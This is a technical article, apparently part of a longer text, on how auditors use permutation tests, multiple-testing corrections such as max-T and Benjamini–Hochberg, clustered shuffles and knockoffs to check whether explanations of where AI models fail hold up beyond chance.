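# Testing explanations of model failures against chance: permutation nulls, knockoffs, decoys and their limits

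## What an explanation of model failures claims, and how luck can imitate one

A failure explanation is a claim about where an AI model's mistakes concentrate. A benchmark score gives only the share of test questions that the model gets wrong. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines the model's behaviour, usually also wants to know whether wrong answers are more common on certain kinds of input, such as long documents or questions that require looking up several facts in turn. Developers need this information to decide what to fix, and users need it to decide where not to rely on the model.

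Explanations of model failures are easy to produce, and among a large number of them some will fit the model's wrong answers by luck. One way to guard against this is to compare a proposed explanation with artificial ones that the auditor knows explain nothing. The auditor can make these by shuffling labels across the test questions, building synthetic copies of a feature (knockoffs), or inventing properties that have nothing to do with the model's answers (decoys). The conclusions the auditor can draw from the comparison depend on exactly what the explanation claims.

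### A property, a slice and a difference

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) puts the claim in a testable form. A scoring rule marks each of the model's answers right or wrong. A *descriptor* is a yes/no property of a test example, such as "this question needs several lookups", and the examples that have the property form its *slice*. The descriptor's *lift* is the model's error rate inside the slice minus its error rate outside.

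Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 8 wrong. Five of the 20 need several lookups, and the model fails on four of those five. It also fails on four of the other fifteen. The error rates are 80% and about 27%, so the lift is 53 percentage points. A negative lift would mean that the model does better inside the slice. (Data-mining texts often use "lift" for a ratio, as Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) do in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*; on that scale 1, rather than 0, means no relation.)

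The counts for these 20 questions are plain facts, so they need no test. The explanation is interesting because it also applies to questions of the same kind that nobody has yet put to the model. The competing claim is the *null hypothesis*, that the descriptor has no relation to the model's errors and the five yes-labels were equally likely to fall on any five questions. There are 15,504 ways to place five labels on 20 questions. In 1,688 of them, or 11%, the lift is at least 53 points in either direction. That share is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By the usual convention, an auditor reports a descriptor only when its p-value is 5% or less, and would therefore leave this one out even though the gap between 80% and 27% may look damning.

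### Where candidate descriptors come from

Many descriptors start as an auditor's hunch. For a long time, a hunch could be tested only if the dataset recorded the property. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) removed that obstacle with SemSlicer, which uses a language model to label every example by whatever criterion the auditor writes down. An auditor can also turn each piece of a benchmark's metadata, such as a question's length, its subject or the number of documents it draws on, into one or more yes/no properties.

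Slice-search tools automate the search for groups of examples on which a model does badly. SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, looks for combinations of feature values, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". It either trains a decision tree around the misclassified examples or starts with single conditions and builds longer combinations. It then compares the model's average loss (a graded measure of wrongness) inside the slice with the loss on the remaining examples, and keeps slices where the difference is both statistically significant and large. It uses a method called alpha-investing to guard against the effects of running many tests. SliceLine, according to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), scores every single-attribute slice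 on a mixture of size and error, then moves to pairs and longer combinations. It can drop a slice that is too small, because every narrower slice within it is also too small. The number of candidates still grows quickly, and ten yes/no attributes yield 1,160 slices of up to three conditions.

Images rarely come with a table of features, so other tools work on a model's internal representations. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *CB-SLICE* that Domino places images in a space shared with text, groups those with similar mispredictions, and retrieves a description for each group. CB-SLICE groups errors by the intermediate concepts that the model got wrong, so it works only on models that predict human-readable concepts before giving an answer. *HiBug2* (2025) instead tags the images, then lists combinations of tags and discards those that match too few examples.

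More recent tools let a language model propose the explanation. LADDER (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) computes the average difference between the images that a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, retrieves sentences that match this difference, and has a language model write hypotheses from them. For a classifier of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, one hypothesis was that it fails when the patient has no chest tube. GH-ESD (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model's general knowledge with descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each image region fits a hypothesis, and the hypothesis is kept if errors rise with the score steeply enough to pass a fixed cut-off. GH-ESD applies this cut-off to the steepest of many overlapping stretches of the data. The cut-off stays the same whether the tool tries ten hypotheses or a thousand, so it doesn't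 give the probability that a useless hypothesis passes.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond a given test set by having a language model write new questions. It steers the search towards questions on which the audited model has tended to fail, then summarises clusters of failures in words. This collects failures efficiently, but the error rate among questions picked this way is not the model's error rate on any fixed kind of question, so a lift computed from them would be hard to interpret.

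A coherent-looking group of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices from Domino and a similar tool called PlaneSpot, along with random samples of misclassified images as a baseline. The participants wrote down where they thought an object detector was failing, and the researchers checked the 180 resulting hypotheses on further images that fitted each description. The two tools led to correct hypotheses more often than the baseline. But the number of images in a slice that matched a participant's description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same slice. All of these tools are best treated as sources of candidate hypotheses. If a tool used the model's errors to propose a hypothesis,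 those same errors cannot be used as an impartial test of it.

### Why the largest lift is too large

Take a library of 41 descriptors, none of which has any relation to the model errors, and test each at the 5% level. If the descriptors are independent of one another, the probability that all 41 tests correctly stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself 41 times, or about 12%. The chance of at least one *false report*, a reported descriptor whose null hypothesis is true, is

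1 − 0.95^41 ≈ 0.88.

On average about two of the 41 will pass. For the 1,160 slices that ten attributes generate, the corresponding average is 58.

The 88% depends on independence, but the averages stay the same however the descriptors overlap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, comparing four models in pairs, which takes six tests. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time, but in simulation the figure was about 19%. Tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together, so the same average number of false positives is concentrated in fewer audits.

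Choosing the descriptor with the largest lift also exaggerates that lift. If a model misses about 40 of 100 questions and each descriptor applies to half of the questions, a single useless descriptor will typically have a lift of around 6 points in one direction or the other. The largest lift among 41 independent useless descriptors will typically be around 24 points.

Luck inflates real effects too. An observed lift is the true lift plus some luck, and the top candidate in a long list has usually been lucky. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, treat this as a general problem of drawing conclusions about whichever candidate looks best. In one of the audits by Repantis and colleagues, a descriptor had a lift of −36 points on the examples used to select it, but only −5 points on separate ones. Selection would produce such a drop, though the drop does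 not prove that the true lift is zero. Luck can also inflate results when an auditor does not pick a winner. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups are too high on average, because sampling noise adds to any real variation.

*The Influence of Lunar Phases on Complications in Cataract Surgery* analyzed 16,965 patients, grouping operations by zodiac sign and by whether the moon was waxing or waning. The group with the most complications (Leo, waxing) differed from the group with the fewest (Taurus, waxing) with a p-value of 0.029. But 24 groups allow 276 pairwise comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, lowers it to 0.00018, and no difference was significant at that level. Hardly anyone will be tempted to explain surgical complications by the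 zodiac, but "the model fails on questions with many named entities" sounds far more sensible, so it is harder to notice when an explanation like that fits only by chance.

### Counting false reports

With a 5% threshold, more than 5% of findings can be false. *Creating falseness* gives an example with 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true. It assumes a *power* of 80%, meaning that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true hypothesis. The tests should then detect 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and, at the 5% level, also pass 45 of the 900 false ones. Of these 125 findings, 36% are false. The share would be higher if fewer of the hypotheses were true.

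The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of an audit's reported descriptors that are false reports, or zero if the audit reports nothing. An auditor can't calculate it, because nobody knows which findings are false. A method can instead limit how the FDP behaves over imagined repetitions of the audit, each with fresh questions of the same kind. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average FDP over those repetitions. The *familywise error rate* (FWER) is the probability that an audit makes at least one false report, where "error" refers to the auditor's mistake rather than the model's.

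The table follows three made-up audit methods through ten repetitions. For simplicity, every repetition reports exactly ten findings.

| Method | False reports among the ten findings, repetition by repetition | FDR | FWER | Highest FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

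All three methods have an FDR of 10%. Method A's lists always contain nine true findings and one false one. Method C's lists are usually entirely correct but occasionally entirely wrong. An auditor who has one list of ten findings and knows only that the FDR is 10% cannot tell which of these situations applies, so they cannot assume that at most one finding is false.

Correlated data can behave much like Method C. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) assigned group labels at random in 10,000 datasets of metabolite measurements, so that every finding had to be false. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for selecting findings from a list of p-values while limiting the FDR, here to 5%. About 96% of the datasets gave no findings, so the guarantee held. In some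 of the others, as many as 85% of the roughly 65 features were significant. Descriptors of test questions are also correlated (long questions tend to name more people and need more lookups), so a long list of findings that agree with one another doesn't prove that most of them are real.

Under the *complete null*, no descriptor in the library has any relation to the errors. Every report is then false, so the FDP is either 0 or 100%, and the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is no larger than the FWER, so a limit on the FWER is stricter. Hämäläinen and Webb note that researchers generally prefer to control the FWER where a false discovery is intolerable, as in approving a medical treatment, and the FDR in exploratory work.

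A stricter test is more likely to miss a real difference. Suppose a model misses 50% of the questions inside a slice and 30% outside, with 50 test questions on each side. A single test at the 5% level will detect this 20-point difference roughly half the time. If the descriptor is one of 41 and the auditor applies the Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting it falls to roughly one in ten. An audit with no significant results may therefore have had too few questions to detect a real difference.

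### Luck, redundancy and cause

An auditor who says that a model fails *because* questions need several lookups is making three claims: that the property's association with failure is not just luck, that related properties don't fully account for it, and that needing several lookups causes the failures. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

Suppose the model misses 60% of the questions that need several lookups and 10% of the rest, whatever their length. If 80% of long questions and 20% of short ones need several lookups, the model will miss 50% of the long questions and 20% of the short ones, so the lift of "long question" is 30 points. This lift is real and will recur in new data, but length doesn't help predict misses once the auditor knows how many lookups a question needs. A similar mistake can occur with combined descriptors. Hämäläinen and Webb describe an imaginary patient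 database in which 40% of smokers have heart disease, and so do 40% of smokers who drink coffee. A search over combinations could return "smokes and drinks coffee" as a high-risk group, though drinking coffee doesn't add to the risk among smokers.

Comparisons with shuffled labels and ordinary decoys test only for luck, and the explanation "long question" would rightly pass them. Knockoffs keep a feature's correlations with the other features but carry no further information about the outcome. They can therefore also show that a feature is redundant, but only given the other properties that have been recorded.

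To learn what caused a failure, an auditor has to build new cases and run the model again. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something like this for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. For example, if an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report, ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that also require a saved file but change the subject, data or format. Once at least three siblings have been tested, it attributes the failure to the agent's general behaviour if the same error recurs in at least two thirds of them, and to the particular task if it recurs in none.

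This improves on reading one transcript, but it doesn't show that the suspected trigger matters. The recurrence rule counts only tasks that contain the trigger, and a task counts if the error recurs in just one of several attempts. With three siblings and three attempts at each, an agent that makes a certain error in 30% of its runs regardless of the task would meet the two-thirds mark about 73% of the time. Running matched tasks without the trigger would show whether the error is more common when the trigger is present.

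### What can be known about the tests themselves

A mathematical proof can show that a test keeps its FDR or FWER below a stated limit for every dataset that meets certain assumptions. It does not show that a given audit meets them, or that the test can detect anything, since a test that never reports anything also stays below the limit. In a simulation, the researcher decides which descriptors are real and can therefore count both false reports and missed relations, but the results apply only to data that resemble the simulated data. An audit of a real model shows what a test reports under working conditions. The truth is usually unknown there, so the best available check is whether a finding holds up on examples that were not used to select it. A negative control runs the whole analysis on data that contain nothing to find, such as real test questions with the model's errors shuffled among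 them. This shuffling makes every report false while preserving the real overlaps between descriptors. Negative controls can reveal faults in a procedure that seemed sound in theory, but they cannot measure power or show how many false reports occur when some descriptors are real.

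## What can be proved about permutation tests

Counting the 15,504 ways to place five yes-labels on 20 questions, as in the first example, is a permutation test. Such a test comes with a proof that a useless descriptor will rarely get a small p-value. The proof assumes that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that under the null hypothesis every reordering of the errors across the examples is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about how hard the questions are or how the model works. Benchmarks often violate exchangeability because many of their questions share a document or a template.

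### The exact test for one descriptor

Suppose again that a model answers 20 questions and gets 8 wrong, but the slice now contains six questions, five of them wrong. The lift is 5/6 − 3/14 = 0.62. The auditor leaves the errors where they are and considers all 38,760 ways of placing six yes-labels on the 20 questions. The lift depends only on how many errors fall in the slice. The number of placements that put *a* errors there is the number of ways to choose *a* of the 8 wrong answers, multiplied by the number of ways to choose the other 6 − *a* from the 12 right ones. The resulting probabilities form the hypergeometric distribution.

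| Errors inside the slice | Lift | Placements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.57 | 924 | 2.4% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 6,336 | 16.3% |
| 2 | −0.10 | 13,860 | 35.8% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 12,320 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4,620 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 672 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 28 | 0.1% |

The lifts in the last two rows are at least as far from zero as the observed one. The first row's lift, −0.57, is slightly closer to zero, so its placements don't count. The last two rows contain 700 of the 38,760 placements, so p = 700/38,760 = 0.018.

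Repantis and colleagues calculate their exact p-values this way, from the size of the lift in either direction. An auditor could instead double the upper-tail probability, which gives 0.036. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, treats both conventions as valid and gives an example in which they differ slightly. Here they differ by a factor of two, so the auditor has to pick one before looking at the results, because taking whichever is smaller would break the guarantee.

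With so few questions, only a few p-values are possible. The smallest are 0.0007, 0.018, 0.042 and 0.16. A test at the 5% level will therefore report a useless descriptor of this kind only 4.2% of the time.

Hemerik's short proof of the guarantee starts by listing the lifts for all possible shuffles and marking off the top 5%. The list, and therefore the cut-off, would be the same if the auditor had started from any shuffled version of the data, because a shuffle of a shuffle is another shuffle. Under the null hypothesis all the versions are equally likely, so the chance that the observed lift is in the marked part is at most 5%.

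The argument works for any set of rearrangements that forms a *group*, meaning that combining two of them or undoing one always gives a rearrangement in the set. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) identifies this property as key to the reasoning behind permutation tests. If an auditor hand-picks shuffles, for example by keeping only those that look well mixed, the set may no longer be a group, and the rate of false reports can then be too high or too low.

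### Sampling the shuffles

Placing 50 labels on 100 questions can be done in about 10^29 ways. The hypergeometric formula still gives an exact answer for a single lift, but there is no such formula for more complicated statistics, such as the largest lift in a library of overlapping descriptors. Auditors then draw a number *B* of random shuffles and count how many (*b*) produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is

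p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

In the worked example, on average 18 of 999 random shuffles would produce a lift at least as large as the observed one, which gives a p-value of (18 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.019.

The 1 counts the observed data. Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement is just another random arrangement, so the observed lift is equally likely to hold any rank among the *B* + 1 lifts. The chance that it is the largest is therefore 1/(*B* + 1), not zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an equivalent method, which adds the original ordering to the sampled ones and then calculates the share of all these orderings whose lift is at least as large as the observed lift.

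*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/B as the p-value produces too many false reports, even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many shuffles would give. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the true false-report rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, and the excess hardly matters for one test but can matter a great deal for thousands. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and a zero survives every correction for multiple testing. For the 1,160 slices that ten yes/no attributes generate, using b/B could produce about one such zero.

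The formula also limits how small a p-value can be. With 41 descriptors, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/41 = 0.0012, so no descriptor can pass with fewer than 819 shuffles, however strong the pattern. The p-values are also invalid if an auditor keeps shuffling until they look good and then stops. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) develops p-values that remain valid under such early stopping.

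### Shuffling once for the whole library

For one descriptor, the auditor can shuffle either the yes-labels or the errors with the same result, since only the pairing between them matters. For a whole library, the two procedures differ. If the auditor shuffles each descriptor's labels separately, the number of examples with each property stays the same, but the overlaps between properties are destroyed. The auditor can preserve those overlaps by leaving all the labels in place, shuffling the errors once and recomputing every lift from that same shuffle. For example, a long question that names many people will then keep both properties in every shuffled audit.

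In an extreme case, an auditor tests ten exact copies of the descriptor in the table. A copy passes if its lift is at least 0.57 in either direction, which has a probability of 4.2%. If the auditor uses the same shuffle of the errors for all ten copies, they pass or fail together, so at least one passes in 4.2% of shuffles. If the auditor shuffles separately for each copy, at least one passes about 35% of the time. An average of 0.42 copies pass under both procedures.

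Repantis and colleagues prove the general version of that last point. At a fixed threshold, the average number of useless descriptors that pass depends only on each descriptor's own chance of passing, not on how the descriptors overlap. Either kind of shuffle therefore works for a rule based on the average count, but a rule based on the largest lift needs the joint shuffle. Otherwise, the rule counts ten versions of one idea as ten independent chances of a false positive and sets the threshold too high.

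### The max-T rule

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed the standard procedure for the largest lift, known as *max-T*. It works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute lift of every descriptor in the library.
2. Shuffle the errors once, recompute all the lifts and write down the largest absolute value.
3. Repeat the second step *B* times.
4. For each descriptor, count the shuffles whose largest lift equals or exceeds that descriptor's observed lift. Add 1 and divide by *B* + 1.
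5. Report the descriptors for which the result is at most 5%.

Under the complete null, the real audit is statistically equivalent to one more shuffle. It makes a false report only if its largest lift ranks in the top 5% when compared with the largest lift from each shuffle, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%, regardless of how the descriptors overlap. Statisticians call this guarantee *weak* control because it covers only the case in which there is nothing to find.

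Auditors usually expect some descriptors to be real, so they need *strong* control, which limits the chance of a false report whatever the mixture of real and useless descriptors. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) states the usual sufficient condition, *subset pivotality*, which requires the lifts of the useless descriptors to vary together in the same way whether or not the other descriptors are real. If this holds, the largest lift among the useless descriptors behaves as it would under the complete null. It can never exceed the largest lift in the whole library, which the auditor used to set the cut-off, so the 5% limit still holds.

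In an audit, the condition holds if the useless descriptors carry no information about the errors when taken together, not just one at a time. Suppose that a model fails when a question has exactly one of two properties, a table or a long text, but not when it has both or neither. If the properties are independent and each is present in half the questions, neither has any lift on average, but together they predict every failure. Shuffling the errors destroys that joint relation, so it may misstate how the two lifts vary together. For this reason, Repantis and colleagues do not claim strong control for arbitrary libraries. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure* (2011) notes that the condition is not strictly necessary, so the error rate can still be right when the condition fails. An auditor who wants guaranteed control can use Bonferroni, which needs only valid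 individual p-values.

In return, max-T offers more power than Bonferroni, which ignores how the tests depend on one another and so has to allow for the worst case. The 2011 paper shows that, under some conditions, max-T's cut-off approaches the one an analyst would choose if they already knew that dependence.

Rare descriptors can reduce this advantage when the auditor uses raw lifts. If a model misses 40 of 100 questions, a useless descriptor present in half the questions will typically have a lift of about 10 points in either direction, while one present in only ten will have about 16. The rare descriptors will therefore often supply the largest lift and raise the threshold for all the others. One solution is to record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest lift, which puts common and rare descriptors on the same scale. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern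 Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) uses this method to search large numbers of yes/no patterns. It also warns that the computation can be extremely demanding, since each shuffle means testing the whole library again.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) needs only a p-value for each of the *L* descriptors and a chosen limit *q* on the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
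2. Compare the smallest with q/L, the second smallest with 2q/L, the third with 3q/L, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than its threshold.
4. Report that descriptor and every descriptor before it.

The worked descriptor has a p-value of 0.018. Suppose it is the only strong one in its library and *q* is 0.10. In a library of five, its threshold is 0.10/5 = 0.02, so it passes. In a library of ten the threshold is 0.01, and in a library of 41 it is 0.0024, so it fails in both. The model's answers are the same in all three cases, and only the number of other explanations the auditor tried has changed.

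A descriptor with a p-value of 0.018 can still pass if enough other descriptors are strong. In the library of ten, the second threshold is 0.02, so both would pass if one other descriptor had a p-value below 0.018. In the library of 41, it would take at least seven others of similar strength. BH can even report descriptors that miss their own threshold. If five p-values are 0.018, 0.045, 0.055, 0.30 and 0.70, the second is above its threshold of 0.04, but the third is below its threshold of 0.06, so BH reports the first three, although the third would fail an ordinary test at the 5% level.

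BH controls the FDR when the p-values are independent. If the final list has *r* entries, a useless descriptor is on it only if its p-value is at most rq/L, which has a probability of at most rq/L. Each useless descriptor on the list makes up 1/r of it, so its average contribution to the FDR is at most (rq/L) × (1/r) = q/L. If L₀ of the *L* descriptors are useless, the FDR is at most qL₀/L, which is never more than *q*. Unlike weak control, this guarantee covers any mixture of real and useless descriptors.

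The multiplication needs justification because *r* depends on the data. It is still valid under a condition called *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof of the same bound under this condition. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) describes PRDS roughly as requiring that learning that one useless descriptor has a small p-value does not make small p-values less likely for other descriptors.

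Overlapping descriptors don't fit this description when lifts are tested in both directions, because two-sided tests with any correlation fail to satisfy PRDS, as *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) points out. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH still kept its limit when the test statistics followed a joint normal distribution, as lifts approximately do in large audits. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproves this with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In it, 96% of the hypotheses are null, and a hidden common factor pushes the null statistics one way and the real ones the other. As a result, the null statistics are sometimes at their most extreme when the real effects lengthen the list and loosen the threshold. At a limit of 1%, the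 FDR is above 1.04%.

That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases. For a limit of 10%, the FDR can reach at least 12.1%. For one-sided tests, where some of the correlations must be negative, it can reach at least 15.2%. The ratio of the worst-case FDR to the limit grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. These constructions use large numbers of hypotheses arranged to inflate the FDR, so a library of 41 ordinary descriptors is unlikely to produce such a large excess. Still, an auditor who reports "FDR at most 10%" for overlapping descriptors is relying on experience with BH, not on a theorem.

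Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that a stricter version, which divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L, has a guarantee under any form of dependence. For 41 descriptors this sum is 4.3, so a limit of 10% becomes 2.3%. For five descriptors it is 2.28, so the threshold for the descriptor in the worked example falls from 0.02 to 0.0088, and the descriptor no longer meets it.

The lifts of mutually exclusive descriptors tend to move in opposite directions. If a benchmark labels each question with one subject, for example, a concentration of errors in history leaves fewer for the other subjects. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a bound on the FDR of BH in such cases without the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, though it describes this bound as a first step, with the hope that tighter ones will follow.

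Some reassuring results about dependent tests apply only to far larger searches. *Robustness of Multiple Testing Procedures Against Dependence* (Clarke and Hall, 2009) shows that when there are very many tests and extreme values are rare enough, false findings stop clustering and methods designed for independent tests become approximately correct. The paper considers around 10,000 tests and models each test statistic as sharing random disturbances only with its neighbours. Descriptors of test questions usually number only in the dozens, and they may all overlap.

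### When the examples come in groups

All these p-values assume that any error could equally well have fallen on any question. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses. If the model misreads the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong. The same can happen with questions generated from one template.

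*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research for how much such grouping increases the variance of an average. If each group has *n* questions and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be for independent questions. With five questions on each of 20 documents and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the average over all 100 questions is about as precise as an average over 33 independent ones.

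Now suppose the descriptor is "the document is long", so all five questions on a document have the same label. A free shuffle scatters these labels across documents and produces lifts that vary much less than the lifts of a useless document-level descriptor actually do. A test that should make a false report 5% of the time will make one about 26% of the time. Adding more questions on the same documents would raise this rate further.

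For average scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which give a wider margin of error when scores within a group agree more closely. These formulas need many groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 and says that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test has a true error rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that standard confidence intervals fail for grouped questions in small evaluations.

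Permutation tests can deal with groups more directly by restricting the shuffle. If a property varies within documents, the auditor can shuffle the errors only among questions on the same document. These restricted shuffles also form a group in the mathematical sense, so Hemerik's proof still applies. It now requires the errors to be exchangeable only within each document, so it holds even if some documents are much harder than others.

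Suppose that the 20 questions in the worked example come from two documents, ten from each. The model misses seven questions on the first document and one on the second. Five of the six slice questions are on the first document, and the model misses all five. It gets the sixth, on the second document, right. The totals and the lift of 0.62 are the same as before. But there are now only 252 × 10 = 2,520 permitted arrangements, and 315 of them give a lift at least this large, so the p-value rises from 0.018 to 0.125. Much of the apparent pattern came from the slice being concentrated on the harder document.

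Restricted shuffling cannot test a property that all questions on a document share, because the lift is then the same in every shuffle. The auditor can instead shuffle complete sets of errors between documents of the same size. This needs a reasonable number of documents. With five, two of which have the property, there are only ten arrangements, so no p-value can be below 0.1.

Exchangeability within a document is an assumption too, and it can fail if two questions on a passage are near-duplicates or the later ones are harder. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* raises a similar concern about models that assume the same correlation within every passage, when some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not.

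### A metric that failed the restricted test

Groups can also consist of models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined four metrics meant to measure how similarly a language model represents different languages. They computed each metric for 21 models from five families, including BLOOM and Qwen3. They trained each model on tasks in English, tested it in other languages and checked whether models with higher metric values did better.

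Average Neuron-Wise Correlation (ANC) measures whether individual neurons respond alike to the same sentence in two languages. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.84. When Holmström and colleagues shuffled the performance scores freely across all 21 models, the p-value was 0.0001, about the smallest that 10,000 shuffles could produce. It rose to 0.405 when they shuffled scores only within families.

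Models in one family share an architecture, training data and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), so the 21 models are closer to five independent cases, as the researchers acknowledge. The free shuffle mixed the families together, so every difference between them counted as evidence about the metric. The restricted shuffle kept those differences in place, and little evidence remained. Another metric, Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), measures how often a word's nearest neighbours inside the model come from other languages. Its p-value was also 0.0001 under free shuffling, but rose only to 0.014 when shuffling was restricted to within families.

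The comparison shows that the p-value of 0.0001 depended on differences between families, which could have many causes other than the one ANC is meant to measure. The result of 0.405 does not prove that ANC is useless within families, because four of the families have five models each and the fifth has one, which leaves little power. Within families, the correlation between ANC and performance ranged from +1.00 for OPT to −0.70 for XGLM.

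### Passing the test by association

Even with the right shuffle and a correct adjustment for the size of the library, these tests test only for plain association. The earlier descriptor "long question" is merely correlated with the need for more lookups, but it counts as a correct finding under both max-T and BH, and more data would only make it more likely to pass.

In one of their audits, Repantis and colleagues had a model look up codes in a set of linked tables, varying the number of lookups and the format of the tables, among other things. The descriptor "long chain of lookups and flattened format" had an error rate of 57.5%, compared with 29.2% for all other questions. BH at *q* = 0.10 selected it, and the pattern replicated on separate examples. The descriptor passed because it included long chains, which had an error rate of 65% overall. Among long-chain questions, the model did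 better with flattened tables (57.5% errors) than without them (72.5%, calculated from the published figures).

Restricted shuffling can expose this when the auditor suspects the right rival explanation. Shuffling the errors only among the long-chain questions would compare 57.5% with 72.5%, and the lift would change sign. But each added rival splits the questions further, and twelve yes/no properties define 4,096 possible groups. In an audit of a few hundred questions, most of the occupied groups might hold a single question, which leaves almost nothing to shuffle. Knockoffs avoid this problem by modelling how the properties vary together.

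## What can be proved about knockoffs and conditional resampling

A test based on knockoffs or conditional resampling has the null hypothesis that a descriptor carries no information about the model's errors beyond what the other descriptors in the library provide. It can therefore rule out the explanation "long question" even when the model fails more often on long questions. The proofs are as rigorous as those for permutation tests, but they rest on a different assumption, which is that the auditor knows, or has estimated well, how the descriptors vary together.

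### Information beyond the other descriptors

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature null if the outcome is independent of it given all the other features. In the earlier example, 80% of long questions and 20% of short ones need several lookups. The model misses 60% of the questions that need several lookups and 10% of the rest. Suppose half the questions are long. "Long question" has a lift of 30 points, but only because long questions more often need several lookups. It is therefore null, and reporting it would count as a false report.

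That verdict depends on which descriptors the auditor recorded. Without the lookup labels, length would carry information about failure, so its null hypothesis would be false. Adding a descriptor to the library can therefore turn a correct finding into a false report, even when the answers stay the same.

Conversely, a descriptor with no lift may still carry information. Candès and colleagues give an example with the same pattern as the earlier model, which fails when a question has a table or a long text, but not both. Once the auditor knows whether a question has a table, the length of the text determines whether the model fails, and vice versa, so a conditional test can detect both properties.

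Logistic regression of the errors on all the descriptors, the obvious test for such information, can produce too many false positives when there are many descriptors relative to examples. When Candès and colleagues simulated this with 500 examples and 200 features, a useless feature was significant at the nominal 5% level 17% to 19% of the time. The rate was still 17% with 5,000 examples and 2,000 features, so more data did not help when the number of features grew in proportion. An audit with 41 descriptors and 100 questions has about the same ratio of features to examples.

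### Why a shuffled copy is a poor rival

One can also add a shuffled copy of every descriptor to the regression and see which originals outperform their copies. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, tested this on simulated data with 300 examples and 100 features, 30 of which affected the outcome. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3. They shuffled whole rows, so the copies kept their correlations with one another. With a target FDR of 20%, the shuffled copies gave an actual FDR of 45.6% over 1,000 trials, while knockoffs gave 12.3%.

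The shuffled copies failed because they had lost their correlations with the originals. A useless original is still correlated with the 30 real features, so it helps to predict the outcome, while its shuffled copy doesn't. Similarly, "long question" has a lift of 30 points, and a shuffled version has a lift of around zero. The original would score far higher than its copy, even though length has no predictive value beyond the number of lookups. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, note that fresh values drawn from the features' correct joint distribution have the same defect.

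### How to build a knockoff

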